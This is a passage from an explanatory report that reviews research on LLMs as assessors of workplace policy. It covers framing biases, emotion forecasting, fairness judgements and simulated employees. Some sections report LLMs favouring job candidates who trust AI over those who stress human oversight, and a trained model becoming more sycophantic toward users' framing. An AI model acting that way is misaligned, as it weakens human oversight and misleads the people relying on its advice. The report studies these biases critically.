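All four models in those studies now have successors. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) retested the yes-no bias on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with different amounts of reasoning. The experiment used 20 established dilemmas and about 1.35 million separate questions.

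A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours whichever option comes last. Huang separated these causes by varying the question (approve or oppose), the order of the options and their labels. The results are on a scale from −1, which means "no" to every question however it is worded, to +1, which means "yes" to every question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, close to the worst possible result. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, although some of this model's answers were unusable. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it had no clear tendency to affirm or deny.

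GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It scored −0.08 on the ordinary yes-no test, which looks almost perfect. But with neutral labels and every surface feature balanced, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In the yes-no format, a bias against the word "yes" had apparently cancelled this out.

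Newer models therefore still have the problem, though its form varies. Every one of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. Opus 5's biases were all small at maximum reasoning, but without reasoning it was sensitive to the word, the position and the label. A leader can't assume that an assessor leans towards "no" just because older ones did.

Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, which a second LLM then classified. These decisions agreed well with numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that much of the instability comes from the yes-no format, and that a leader who asks for a written assessment will see less of it than one who asks for a one-word answer.

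The preference for inaction has been retested less thoroughly. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one version of a dilemma, a friend is waiting for your approval before putting down a badly injured deer, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the other, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. The eight models tested were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

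The models answered "no" to both versions in 6.3% to 55% of cases, averaging about 30%. That average is high partly because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which ethical theories conflict, expecting these to bring out the bias. In a random sample of all the dilemmas they had prepared, the average was about 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both versions least often, but it answered "yes" to both 22.7% of the time, so it was less consistent overall than Llama 3.1 70B.

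In this design, doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that favoured the word would appear to favour inaction. Lee and colleagues also count a double "no" as bias, but it is defensible under some moral theories. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than allowing one could refuse both to order the killing and to interfere with it. The argument that a changed verdict must be an error is therefore weaker here than for "adopt" and "reject", where the situation stays the same.

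### How inaction protects the existing policy

In a decision about policy, doing nothing means keeping the current rule. Suppose a firm requires two office days a week and asks whether to move to four. An assessor biased towards inaction advises against the change. If the four-day rule is already in force and staff ask for two days, it advises against that as well, even though the commutes and the benefits of meeting in person are the same in both cases.

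The bias towards existing policies does damage only when the existing policy is worse than the alternative. Otherwise, it leads to the right advice by accident. A firm that used such an assessor to review all its rules would make few bad changes, but it would keep harmful rules it should have repealed. Employees who suffer under those rules would have to make a stronger case than those who benefit.

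A bias towards answering "no" can reinforce the bias towards inaction or work against it. If the question is "should we change this rule?", both biases favour keeping the rule. If the question is "should we keep this rule?", the bias towards inaction favours "yes" and the other favours "no", so the advice depends on which is stronger. Whoever drafts the question can therefore influence the answer without meaning to.

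Caution about changing a policy can be reasonable. Employees may have bought houses or arranged childcare because of the current rule, and a new one can have unforeseen effects. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts serve people well in many circumstances, so anyone who wants to remove them from LLMs has to decide which are worth keeping. But an assessor can state the drawbacks of a change as reasons for a leader to weigh, while caution that comes from the form of the question gives the leader no such reasons.

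### Irrelevant feelings in the prompt

A leader may also paste in material irrelevant to the policy's merits. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) based their method on experiments on people, some of which suggest that we become more helpful when we smell cinnamon rolls. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and put one before each moral question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, while an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell.

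Unpleasant stories generally made the models choose worse actions and judge other people more harshly. The effect was largest in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run accident. In those cases, the stories reduced one model's probability of choosing the action that followed the moral rule by an average of more than 30 percentage points.

The 30-point figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and is measured against a baseline with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop in clear cases was a little over 10 points. Llama did worse after any kind of story, including pleasant ones, so much of the 30 points may be due to the distraction of extra text rather than its emotional content. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions. Pictures had much weaker effects than stories.

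Shaw and colleagues concede that what counts as irrelevant is also debatable. In one case, Qwen3 4B's reasoning included the possibility that the user's dirty flat had left him in a bad mood, which could affect what he would do. This is reasonable to consider when predicting someone's behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what he should do.

A workplace version might place a draft attendance rule below a bitter email thread about parking. The thread has no bearing on whether the rule is fair, but it could help predict how staff will react, so a leader who wants to know both can't simply remove all emotional material. There is little evidence that such a thread would sway a current large model. If it did, telling the model to ignore the thread might not help, because when tested, that instruction did not consistently reduce the effect and made it larger in some models. Letting the models reason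 first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Opposite claims about work

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used workplace topics in *BiasLab*, unlike the experiments so far. They gave ten LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, pairs of opposite claims on six subjects, such as remote work and the hiring of older people. They repeated each claim 30 times in each of 12 languages, with varying instructions, and collected 43,200 responses. Each response scored from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement.

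The table gives some of the average scores. Guey and colleagues reverse the sign for the second claim in each pair, but the table uses the original sign, so a positive number always means agreement.

| Model | First claim | Score | Opposite claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Remote work is more productive than office work | +0.97 | Office work is more productive | −0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | Remote work is more productive than office work | +0.07 | Office work is more productive | −1.06 |
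| GPT-5.2 | Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers | −2.00 | Female managers tend to be more effective | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B | Candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others | −0.21 | They do not perform as well | −1.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | A five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week | +0.51 | A four-day week benefits them more | +1.10 |

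GPT-5.2's answers on remote work are consistent. Qwen3 is almost neutral when asked whether remote work is more productive, but firmly disagrees when asked whether office work is more productive. Its answers are also compatible, but a leader would get a different impression depending on which question they asked.

The models' answers about managers are consistent, because the claims that men manage better and that women manage better are both false if they manage equally well. Guey and colleagues describe most models as partly endorsing the claim that women are more effective, but by their own scoring nearly all the models rejected it, though less strongly than the claim about men. This unequal response could matter in a promotion dispute, but it is much weaker than a belief that women manage better.

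The last two rows show real contradictions. On average, Qwen3 rejected both the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others and the statement that they do not. Llama 4 Maverick agreed both that five days are better and that four days are better. So Qwen3 tended to disagree and Llama 4 Maverick tended to agree, which fits Huang's finding that the direction of the bias varies. These are averages over many languages and instructions, so individual answers were often more coherent.

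For the attendance rule, the agreement between models may matter more than the contradictions. All ten models favoured remote over office work, with overall scores between +0.34 and +0.94, and no language reversed this preference. A model assessing the firm's rule may therefore start with a mild preference against it before reading the details. Consulting a second model wouldn't reveal this, because the second model probably shares the preference. The preference isn't clearly correct, either. The Trip.com trial found that hybrid work had no effect on performance reviews, although hybrid work is not the same as fully remote work.

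Every model also judged that AI-assisted hiring finds better candidates than hiring by humans alone. Guey and colleagues point out that the models were AI systems judging the use of AI.

### Attitudes to AI in hiring and on boards

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested for a related preference, favouring people who trust AI. They took 566 real résumés that did not mention AI and had an LLM rewrite the personal introduction in four ways, keeping the qualifications the same. One version expressed confidence in AI and automation, a sceptical one stressed verification and human oversight, a neutral one mentioned using AI as a practical tool, and a generalist one left AI out. Seven LLMs then chose between two versions of the same résumé at a time, with each pair shown in both orders.

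The score for a pair is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. GPT-4o chose the trusting candidate over the sceptical one with a score of 80.7, which means about nine wins in ten if there were few ties. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet the score was 45.2. All seven models ranked the sceptical candidate below each of the other three versions, but Gemini 3 Flash chose the neutral version over the trusting one with a score of 34.5.

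This is a looser framing test than the others, because a candidate's attitude to AI is a fact about them, and possibly a relevant one. Someone who insists on checking automated output could be a better hire for many jobs. That makes the penalty harder to defend, but it also means that attitude to AI may be a legitimate reason for scores to differ.

In the second part, GPT-4o played the members of company boards, each made up entirely of one of the four types. The boards voted on proposals, some sound and some containing a fatal flaw such as a breach of regulations or inconsistent arithmetic. The trusting and sceptical boards both approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. The trusting board also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, while the neutral board approved 77.0%, the generalist board 51.4% and the sceptical board 14.9%.

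These numbers come from GPT-4o playing assigned roles, and the sceptic's role included an instruction to value verification, so GPT-4o unsurprisingly found more flaws in that role. The numbers still show how much the description of an assessor's role can change its verdict on the same document. A leader who tells an assessor to act as a "forward-looking executive" may get a much more lenient review than one who asks it to act as a careful auditor.

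In a framing test, the boards also judged each proposal twice, with identical text but labelled once as AI-generated and once as written by a human. The trusting board's approval rate was the same under both labels. The sceptical board's approval rate was 9.1 percentage points lower under the AI label. Among flawed proposals, the gap was 13.5 points.

Mao and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's hiring bias by telling it to ignore candidates' attitudes to AI. This overcorrected the preference for the trusting candidate over the neutral one, from +36.6 to −41.7, and increased the sceptic's penalty relative to the generalist from 12.9 to 81.6. They got better results by having the model score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record attitude in a field that did not count. This cut the trusting candidate's lead over the generalist from 81.1 to 13.6, but the sceptic still lost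 heavily to all the others.

These findings matter most for policies about AI itself. A rule that a person must check every automated decision about staff uses the same language of oversight that counted against the sceptical candidates, so an assessor might undervalue it, though none of these experiments tested a policy of this kind.

### Training for consistency

Developers might train away inconsistency without making the assessor more accurate. In the example of the twenty policies, the assessor gave one right and one wrong answer about each of the six disputed policies, making six wrong answers. Suppose that after more training it advises adopting all six, however the question is worded, and that three of them are unfair. It now gives two wrong answers about each of those three, which again makes six. The rate of reversals has fallen from 30% to zero, but the number of errors is the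 same, and the leader no longer has reversals as a warning that the advice may be wrong.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, saw something similar in a real model. They hoped that rewarding good arguments would improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, argue each one using five ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers at a time, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it judged best argued, whether or not their verdicts were right.

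The model was more decisive after the training. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. It also hedged less and used words like "must" and "should" more often.

The model's judgement did not improve. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The share of personal conflicts in which it sided with the narrator, whichever party was narrating, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Siding with the narrator in this way is a form of sycophancy. The share of replies that accepted a questionable premise in the user's account rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and it also rose when a larger model marked the same replies.

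The trade-off was starker when the researchers used the original model without further training and showed it four worked examples before each question. Changing the order of the options then reversed only 2.1% of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict adopts the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. If a leader introduces the attendance rule with "since teamwork has collapsed, we need people back", the model could give a firm answer that assumes teamwork has collapsed and stays the same however the options are ordered.

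The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training only once, so the exact numbers may not apply to the large models that leaders use. However, the model became more consistent without judging better in all three versions.

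## Comparisons with people's measured emotions and fairness judgements

Framing tests can't show whether an assessor is right about how people feel, so researchers also compare its answers with a reference judgement. LLMs do best in these comparisons on tests of emotional intelligence, which psychologists designed to measure how well people understand and handle emotions.

### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

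*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) compares six LLMs with people on five of these tests. The models included two versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. They averaged 81%, against 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them. Every model beat the human average on every test. All six models now have successors, which would probably do at least as well.

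In a typical item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The intended answer is presumably relief. The test's answers come from appraisal theory rather than from interviews with people who had been in these situations. The theory holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate events, so relief, for example, follows when something unwelcome goes away.

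The other tests also have answers fixed in advance. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you choose among five responses, which range from cancelling the meeting so you can comfort him to putting him off until another day. The correct answer comes from a theory of when it is best to accommodate, compromise, collaborate, compete or avoid. For another test, experts decided which action would help most.

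The 25-point gap may be somewhat inflated. Many people in the original samples were students, and when Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests to new online participants, using short forms of two tests, the average was 62%. Some of the items are also freely available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. But the models scored highest, at 86%, on a workplace test whose items are copyrighted, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

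### Emotion knowledge and emotion forecasting

These scores measure emotion knowledge, or knowledge of what people typically feel in a given kind of situation. A leader who asks how staff will take a new policy wants an emotion forecast, a prediction of how those particular people will feel.

A leader could learn from an LLM with perfect emotion knowledge that people resent losing a freedom they are used to, and that they get angrier if they think someone could have decided otherwise. But forecasting reactions to the four-day attendance rule also requires knowing how each of the 1,000 employees will evaluate it. One has a sick parent at home and is frightened. Another lives alone and is glad the office will be full again. A third has already accepted another job and hardly cares. Appraisal theory can explain all three reactions, but the announcement doesn't show how many employees are in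 each position.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) found a similar gap in GPT-4, now an old model. The study used 1,200 short accounts of events in the writers' lives. Each writer had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on 21 points, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. Five readers had then tried to judge the same things from the text, and GPT-4 was given the same task.

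GPT-4 agreed with the average reader more than with the author on 20 of the 21 points. For pleasantness, its agreement was 0.80 with the authors and 0.91 with the readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For urgency, it was 0.26 and 0.47. The one exception was whether the author could accept the consequences of the event, where it scored 0.12 with the authors and 0.08 with the readers. Unfortunately, whether people can accept the consequences is close to what a leader wants to know about a new policy.

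The average reader matched the authors about as well as GPT-4 did, so much of the error probably comes from information the authors left out of the text. A newer model may read more carefully, but it can't recover that information. Policies contain even less of it because they don't describe anyone's experience.

### Emotions reported by the people who felt them

Many tests of emotion recognition treat outside annotators' opinions as the correct answers. A model can score well on them by predicting what an observer would say, as GPT-4 seems to have done. Only a few studies compare models' answers with what the people concerned say they felt.

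For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked every emotion their own posts expressed from a list of 27 emotions and a neutral option. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts, as did two groups of human readers. One group shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author, and the other differed on at least two of these.

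Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of the author's emotions that were identified. The LLMs averaged 0.40, readers from the author's own demographic group 0.32, and readers from other groups 0.28. Averaged over the emotions, the LLMs identified 50% of those the authors reported, while readers from other groups identified 24%. But only 38% of the LLMs' labels were right, about the same as for the human readers.

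This test is hard because there are 28 options, and even labelling excitement as joy counts as an error. An LLM may still be better than a leader at guessing the emotions behind written comments, particularly those from staff whose background the leader doesn't share. However, giving the LLMs the writer's demographic details improved their labels only marginally. The task is also easier than forecasting emotions, because the writers had already put their feelings into words.

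How strongly people feel is harder to judge than whether the feeling is pleasant. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited) immediately afterwards. A small open LLM, gpt-oss-20B, estimated both ratings from transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation. It scored higher on activation, 0.24, in a set of acted conversations, but those speakers had rated themselves later, while watching the recordings.

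Human observers had the same difficulty. Their ratings of the monologues agreed moderately with the speakers' own ratings on valence but not at all on activation. An employee who writes "this will be difficult for me" about the attendance rule could be mildly annoyed or desperate, and neither an LLM nor a colleague can reliably tell which from the words.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20B's agreement on valence rose to 0.8 for the monologues that seemed most personally significant to the speaker, but was close to zero for the least significant. If this holds for policies, comments from the employees with most at stake would be the easiest to interpret. However, gpt-oss-20B also rated the significance of each monologue, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors. The monologues it rated highly may partly be ones that are easy for this LLM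 to judge.

### Reactions to bureaucratic red tape

*Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a public administration study, is the closest match to a forecast of a policy's emotional effects. It compared LLMs with people who had taken part in laboratory experiments in Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing. Red tape here means procedures that take effort but serve no useful purpose.

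The participants learned that their payment would be doubled. Some would get the extra money straight away. The rest had to fill in their personal details again and wait at least 30 days for a bank transfer. Software then inferred their emotions from video of their faces. Among those who faced the red tape, the three strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion in Germany, and fear, surprise and anger in mainland China.

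Ni and colleagues had four LLMs predict the strength of each emotion, and compared each model's top three with the human top three using

overlap = emotions on both lists ÷ different emotions on the two lists combined.

Suppose a model predicts anger, frustration and confusion for both Germany and mainland China. If only anger is also among the emotions measured in mainland China, and the predicted and measured lists contain five different emotions in total, the overlap is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. Two shared emotions would give 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50.

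The researchers tested the models with a plain English prompt and with cultural prompts. Each cultural prompt was written in the local language and described a citizen's job, political opinions and scores for national values such as individualism. The table gives the overlaps, averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | Germany, plain prompt | Germany, cultural prompt | Mainland China, plain prompt | Mainland China, cultural prompt |
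|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With cultural prompts, GPT-5 named all three German emotions but typically only one of the three Chinese ones. No model put fear in its top three for mainland China. The cultural prompts barely changed the predictions for mainland China, except for making Gemini's worse. GPT-4o matched the German reaction perfectly even when the prompt didn't mention Germany, which suggests that its default reaction is the German one.

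The overlap score doesn't measure how much the red tape changed people's feelings, so Ni and colleagues also counted the emotions that differed reliably between the two conditions. With cultural prompts, Gemini had an overlap of 0.50 for Germany, yet red tape made no reliable difference to any of the emotions it predicted. People in Hong Kong showed no clear emotional reaction to the red tape, but GPT-5 with the plain prompt predicted a reliable change in half of the emotions. With the cultural prompt, it predicted a reliable change in only 12%.

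The improvement with cultural prompting may have little to do with knowledge of Hong Kong if the experiment used prompts like the Hong Kong sample that Ni and colleagues publish. That sample has the same value scores as the one for mainland China and describes a citizen applying for a passport in Beijing.

The study is a pilot with a single scenario, in which the news is good but has a drawback. An attendance rule, by contrast, takes something away from people, and they have to live with it for years.

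The human measurements are also open to question. Ni and colleagues prefer faces to questionnaires because they consider them more objective, but psychologists dispute how well anyone can infer emotions from faces. Tak and Gratch cite a 2019 review of the difficulties by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. People may frown because they are concentrating, and fear can look like surprise, since both widen the eyes. The software may therefore have mislabelled other expressions as fear in Beijing, in which case the models did better than their scores suggest. A firm could not easily check this by filming its own staff, partly because the law limits emotion recognition at work.

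### Stronger reactions to unfairness

LLMs may also name the right emotion but exaggerate it. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults watched one player divide 30 points with another. The splits ranged from equal to 20–10 in the first player's favour. The observers rated their feelings from −100 to +100, and could then give up part of their own 10 points to wipe out the first player's earnings. Four LLMs did the same task in mid-2025, each answering as 1,017 simulated people with the participants' ages, genders and psychological test scores.

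After unfair splits, the models' emotion ratings were more negative than people's, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3, 26 for o3-mini, 40 for GPT-3.5 and 48 for DeepSeek-R1. After equal splits, the ratings were more positive than people's for every model except GPT-3.5. The models produced these ratings as text while playing a role, so the ratings needn't mean that the models feel anything.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high. The models also gave less weight than people to the cost of punishing. If an AI assessor's forecasts of emotion jump in the same way, it will predict almost as much anger over a trivial inequality as over a serious one. However, Liu and colleagues found the jump in the models' own decisions to punish, and did not test whether it also occurs in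 forecasts about other people.

The small stakes may explain part of the gap. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so an observer's 10 points were worth only 0.1 yuan, and the observers themselves had lost nothing. They had little reason to be upset, but the models may have reacted to the described unfairness as though it mattered more. A model that overestimates bystanders' anger might well underestimate the anger of people whose own pay is cut or whose commute gets longer.

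### Stricter standards of fairness

A leader may want to know how staff will feel about a policy and whether they will accept it as fair. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the same allocation problems to LLMs and to 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. Each person judged ten cases, giving 1,500 human answers to compare with each model's.

The participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and places a value on each item. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. A quarter of the total would be $59, so this $73 share meets a standard called proportionality. A stricter standard, envy-freeness, requires that no pirate prefers another's share to their own. Whether this division is envy-free depends on how the other three divide the remaining eight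 items.

The main models matched the individual person's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, matched 61%, and the small Phi-4 did best. No model could have reached 100%, because people often gave different answers to the same problem. But GPT-5.6 Terra also missed the most common human answer about a third of the time. The models agreed with people most often when the share was very large or very small, where people also agreed with one another.

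Most of the models were stricter than people. Han and colleagues asked some participants whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair.

| Judge | Said the share was acceptable (%) | Kept the share when offered a swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 |
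| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 | 26 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were close to people's on the swap question but far from them on acceptability. People distinguished between a share they could accept and the best one available. The more advanced models hardly made this distinction, and seem to have treated the existence of a better share as a reason to reject their own. A model that judged the attendance rule this way would mistake envy for a sense of injustice, because an employee may wish she had her colleague's exception and still think the rule acceptable.

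Strictness is a problem because perfectly envy-free divisions often don't exist when the items can't be split, as with parking spaces, holiday weeks and exceptions to an attendance rule. Firms then have to settle for an approximately fair division. Han and colleagues found that people accepted such compromises about half the time, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did. A leader who relied on such a model could abandon a rota that most staff would have tolerated.

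Some participants also gave up a better share so that another pirate could benefit, but most of the models never did. When a swap would have benefited both sides or harmed neither, every model accepted it more than 80% of the time, while people accepted it less than half the time. A model could therefore fail to predict that some employees will accept a worse deal to help a colleague, or turn down a trade that looks advantageous.

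Han and colleagues deliberately left need, merit and past disadvantage out of their pirate problems, although employees often argue about these. The problems also test only distributive justice, because nobody consults the pirates or explains the division to them. The result therefore supports a fairly narrow warning that an LLM may set a higher bar for an acceptable share than the people who receive it.

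### Wrong emotion, wrong intensity, wrong group

Mistaking one emotion for another matters most when the two lead people to behave differently. Angry employees may complain or appeal, while frightened ones may keep quiet. A leader who expects anger about the attendance rule and hears no complaints may conclude that staff have accepted it. The remedy differs too. Angry commuters may want the rule changed, while employees who suspect it is a prelude to redundancies need to hear whether their jobs are safe. The failure to predict fear in Beijing would be a serious error of this kind if the software read the faces correctly.

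Errors in predicting the intensity of feelings do less harm if they are uniform. Suppose staff would rate their feelings about two drafts of the rule at −10 and −40 on Liu and colleagues' scale. An assessor that makes everything 25 points more negative would predict −35 and −65. The leader would overestimate the anger but still choose the better draft. An assessor that predicts −60 for any unequal rule would give both drafts the same score, which would not help the leader choose. Leaders may also learn to ignore an assessor that always predicts outrage, even when it is right.

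Misjudging which group a policy affects is probably the most dangerous error, because the average can conceal it. If 900 employees feel neutral about a rule and 100 long-distance commuters feel −80, the average is −8, the same as if all 1,000 were slightly annoyed at −8. An assessor that predicted the second situation when the first was true would get the average right but miss that a tenth of the workforce was miserable. In the Trip.com trial, days working from home made a large difference to how many non-managers quit and almost none to how many managers did, so a forecast for the average employee would have been wrong for both groups.

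The evidence is also thinnest on whether an LLM can predict which groups within one organisation a policy will upset. None of these studies tested this. Ni and colleagues compared whole countries, and Li and colleagues found that demographic details barely helped LLMs to read posts that people had already written. A leader can ask for a separate forecast for each group, or have the LLM answer as individual employees, but the extra detail may not make the forecast more accurate.

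## Simulated employees as a forecast of reactions

A leader who asks an LLM how "staff" will react gets one answer for 1,000 people. The leader can instead prompt the LLM to answer 1,000 times, each time as a particular worker, and count the answers. These simulated employees let the leader survey a stand-in for the workforce before announcing the attendance rule. The survey is useful as a forecast only if the simulated carers and commuters react like the real ones, and most of the evidence on that comes from simulations of other kinds of people.

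### From personnel records to a simulated workforce

*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) describes how a firm could build a simulated workforce. The firm would first collect data on every employee who consents. Personnel records supply each person's role, team and manager. Questionnaires measure engagement with work, trust in the team, creativity and psychological safety, the sense that one can take risks in front of colleagues. Other surveys cover the organisation's culture.

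An LLM then receives the employee's role, demographic details and questionnaire scores. The role and demographic details lead it towards answers typical of such people, and the scores adjust those answers to fit the individual. For example, its answers for two accountants of the same age would differ if one trusted her team and the other didn't.

The next step is to simulate workdays, using either real events from office software, such as a morning of back-to-back meetings, or events invented by an LLM. The simulated employees can also talk to one another, more often within teams than between them, and what happens on one day affects how they feel on the next.

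The policy changes the employees' simulated workdays. Under the attendance rule, an employee who used to work from home on Thursdays now has to commute, and her manager may have refused her an exception. The leader then gives the simulated employees the usual questionnaires and can interview any of them about their reasons. The leader can also test three versions of the rule on the same workforce from the same starting point, which is impossible with real people.

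Vaid and Whillans mainly want to forecast reactions to new AI tools, although they mention return-to-office mandates as something governments might one day test this way. To test the attendance rule, a firm would have to add questions about distress and fairness, as well as facts that personnel files often lack, such as who looks after a sick parent. A person, or an LLM playing a manager, would also have to decide how often managers refuse exceptions, which is a large part of what the leader wants to know.

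The article is a proposal. Vaid and Whillans mention building and validating such a platform but give no results from it. They discuss safeguards such as consent, public disclosure and impact assessments, and expect simulation to improve real pilots, not replace them.

Companies are offering these simulations before validating them. Deeper Signals markets Ekho as "The Digital Twin for HR", and its research memo includes a validation plan. The company offers to run each scenario thousands of times and report a range of likely outcomes. That range shows how much the simulation varies between runs, so if every run underestimates the carers' distress, the range will be narrow but still wrong.

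### Five tests of a simulated workforce

Vaid and Whillans also say firms should check such a system with five tests. The first four compare simulated employees' states with data from real employees on their average levels, how much they vary within a person over time, how different states move together, and how gradually they change. The fifth tests whether the simulation reproduces the known effects of past policy changes.

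Suppose a firm's weekly surveys put average engagement at 4.8 out of 7. A typical employee's score moves up or down by half a point from week to week, trust in the team tends to fall when engagement does, and a bad week usually carries over into the next. A simulation that gave everyone 4.8 every week would pass the first test and fail the others. For the fifth test, the firm could use its past move from one office day a week to two, when engagement fell by 0.3. Simulated employees given the same change should show a similar fall. This test matters most for a leader, because a simulation could reproduce ordinary weeks accurately and still get the response to a new rule wrong.

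For *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) created 300 fictional employees with personality traits drawn from published population norms. One LLM wrote a portrait of each employee and an account of six workdays. Vaid and Whillans then asked another 36 LLMs to read the same accounts and rate each employee's engagement, psychological safety, creativity and trust at the end of every day. They compared the ratings from the 34 LLMs that produced complete data with published findings about real people.

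On average, the LLMs matched the direction of known relationships, such as conscientious people being more engaged, 84.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Most also divided the variation between differences among people and changes within a person in roughly the right proportions. But they generally failed to reproduce the shape of the distributions and the correlations within a person.

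The benchmark measures errors in day-to-day variation with

variance error = | log (simulated standard deviation ÷ human standard deviation) |.

The best LLM on this measure, the mid-sized Gemma 2 27B, scored 0.043. With natural logarithms, that means its standard deviation was about 4% off. The smallest Gemma model scored 0.427, which means about 50% too much variation or 35% too little, but it got the direction of relationships right 74.6% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better at day-to-day variation, so a firm can't assume that the newest LLM will solve the problem.

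The benchmark covers only the first four tests, and it uses published norms instead of a firm's own data. None of the 300 simulated employees corresponds to a real person, and no policy changes during their six days. The LLMs may also have learned the direction of many relationships from psychology papers in their training data. It is therefore still unclear whether simulated employees respond to a new policy as real ones do.

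### The right average and the wrong people

Suppose the attendance rule has come into force and the firm measures distress on a scale from 1 to 7. The 900 staff without caring responsibilities score 2, and the 100 carers score 6.5. The average is

(900 × 2 + 100 × 6.5) ÷ 1,000 = 2.45.

A simulation that gave every employee 2.45 would have exactly the right average but miss every badly affected person.

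The Wasserstein distance detects this kind of error. It is the average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match the other set, using the least total movement. Here, 900 of the simulated scores must fall by 0.45 and 100 must rise by 4.05, so the distance is

(900 × 0.45 + 100 × 4.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.81.

A perfect match would give 0. The carers are a tenth of the staff but account for half of the distance.

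A simulation can also predict the average effect of a change correctly while missing who benefits. Suppose the firm considers exempting carers, which would reduce their distress from 6.5 to 3 and the average from 2.45 to 2.10. A simulation that gave everyone 2.45 under the original rule and 2.10 under the amended one would get the effect on the average right. But the leader would see a 0.35-point improvement for everybody and might decide that an exemption wasn't worth the paperwork, when it would relieve 100 people of severe distress.

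The Wasserstein distance can also miss errors, because it compares two sets of scores regardless of which employees they belong to. If the simulation gave 6.5 to 100 recent graduates and 2 to the carers, the distance would be zero. A firm therefore has to compare the scores group by group as well.

### Reproducing effects without the spread

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used the Wasserstein distance to test whether 11 LLMs can stand in for people in nine published operations management experiments. In most of these, people had played managers who ordered stock, bid in auctions or forecast demand. The LLMs included GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and several sizes of Qwen 2.5, all of which now have successors.

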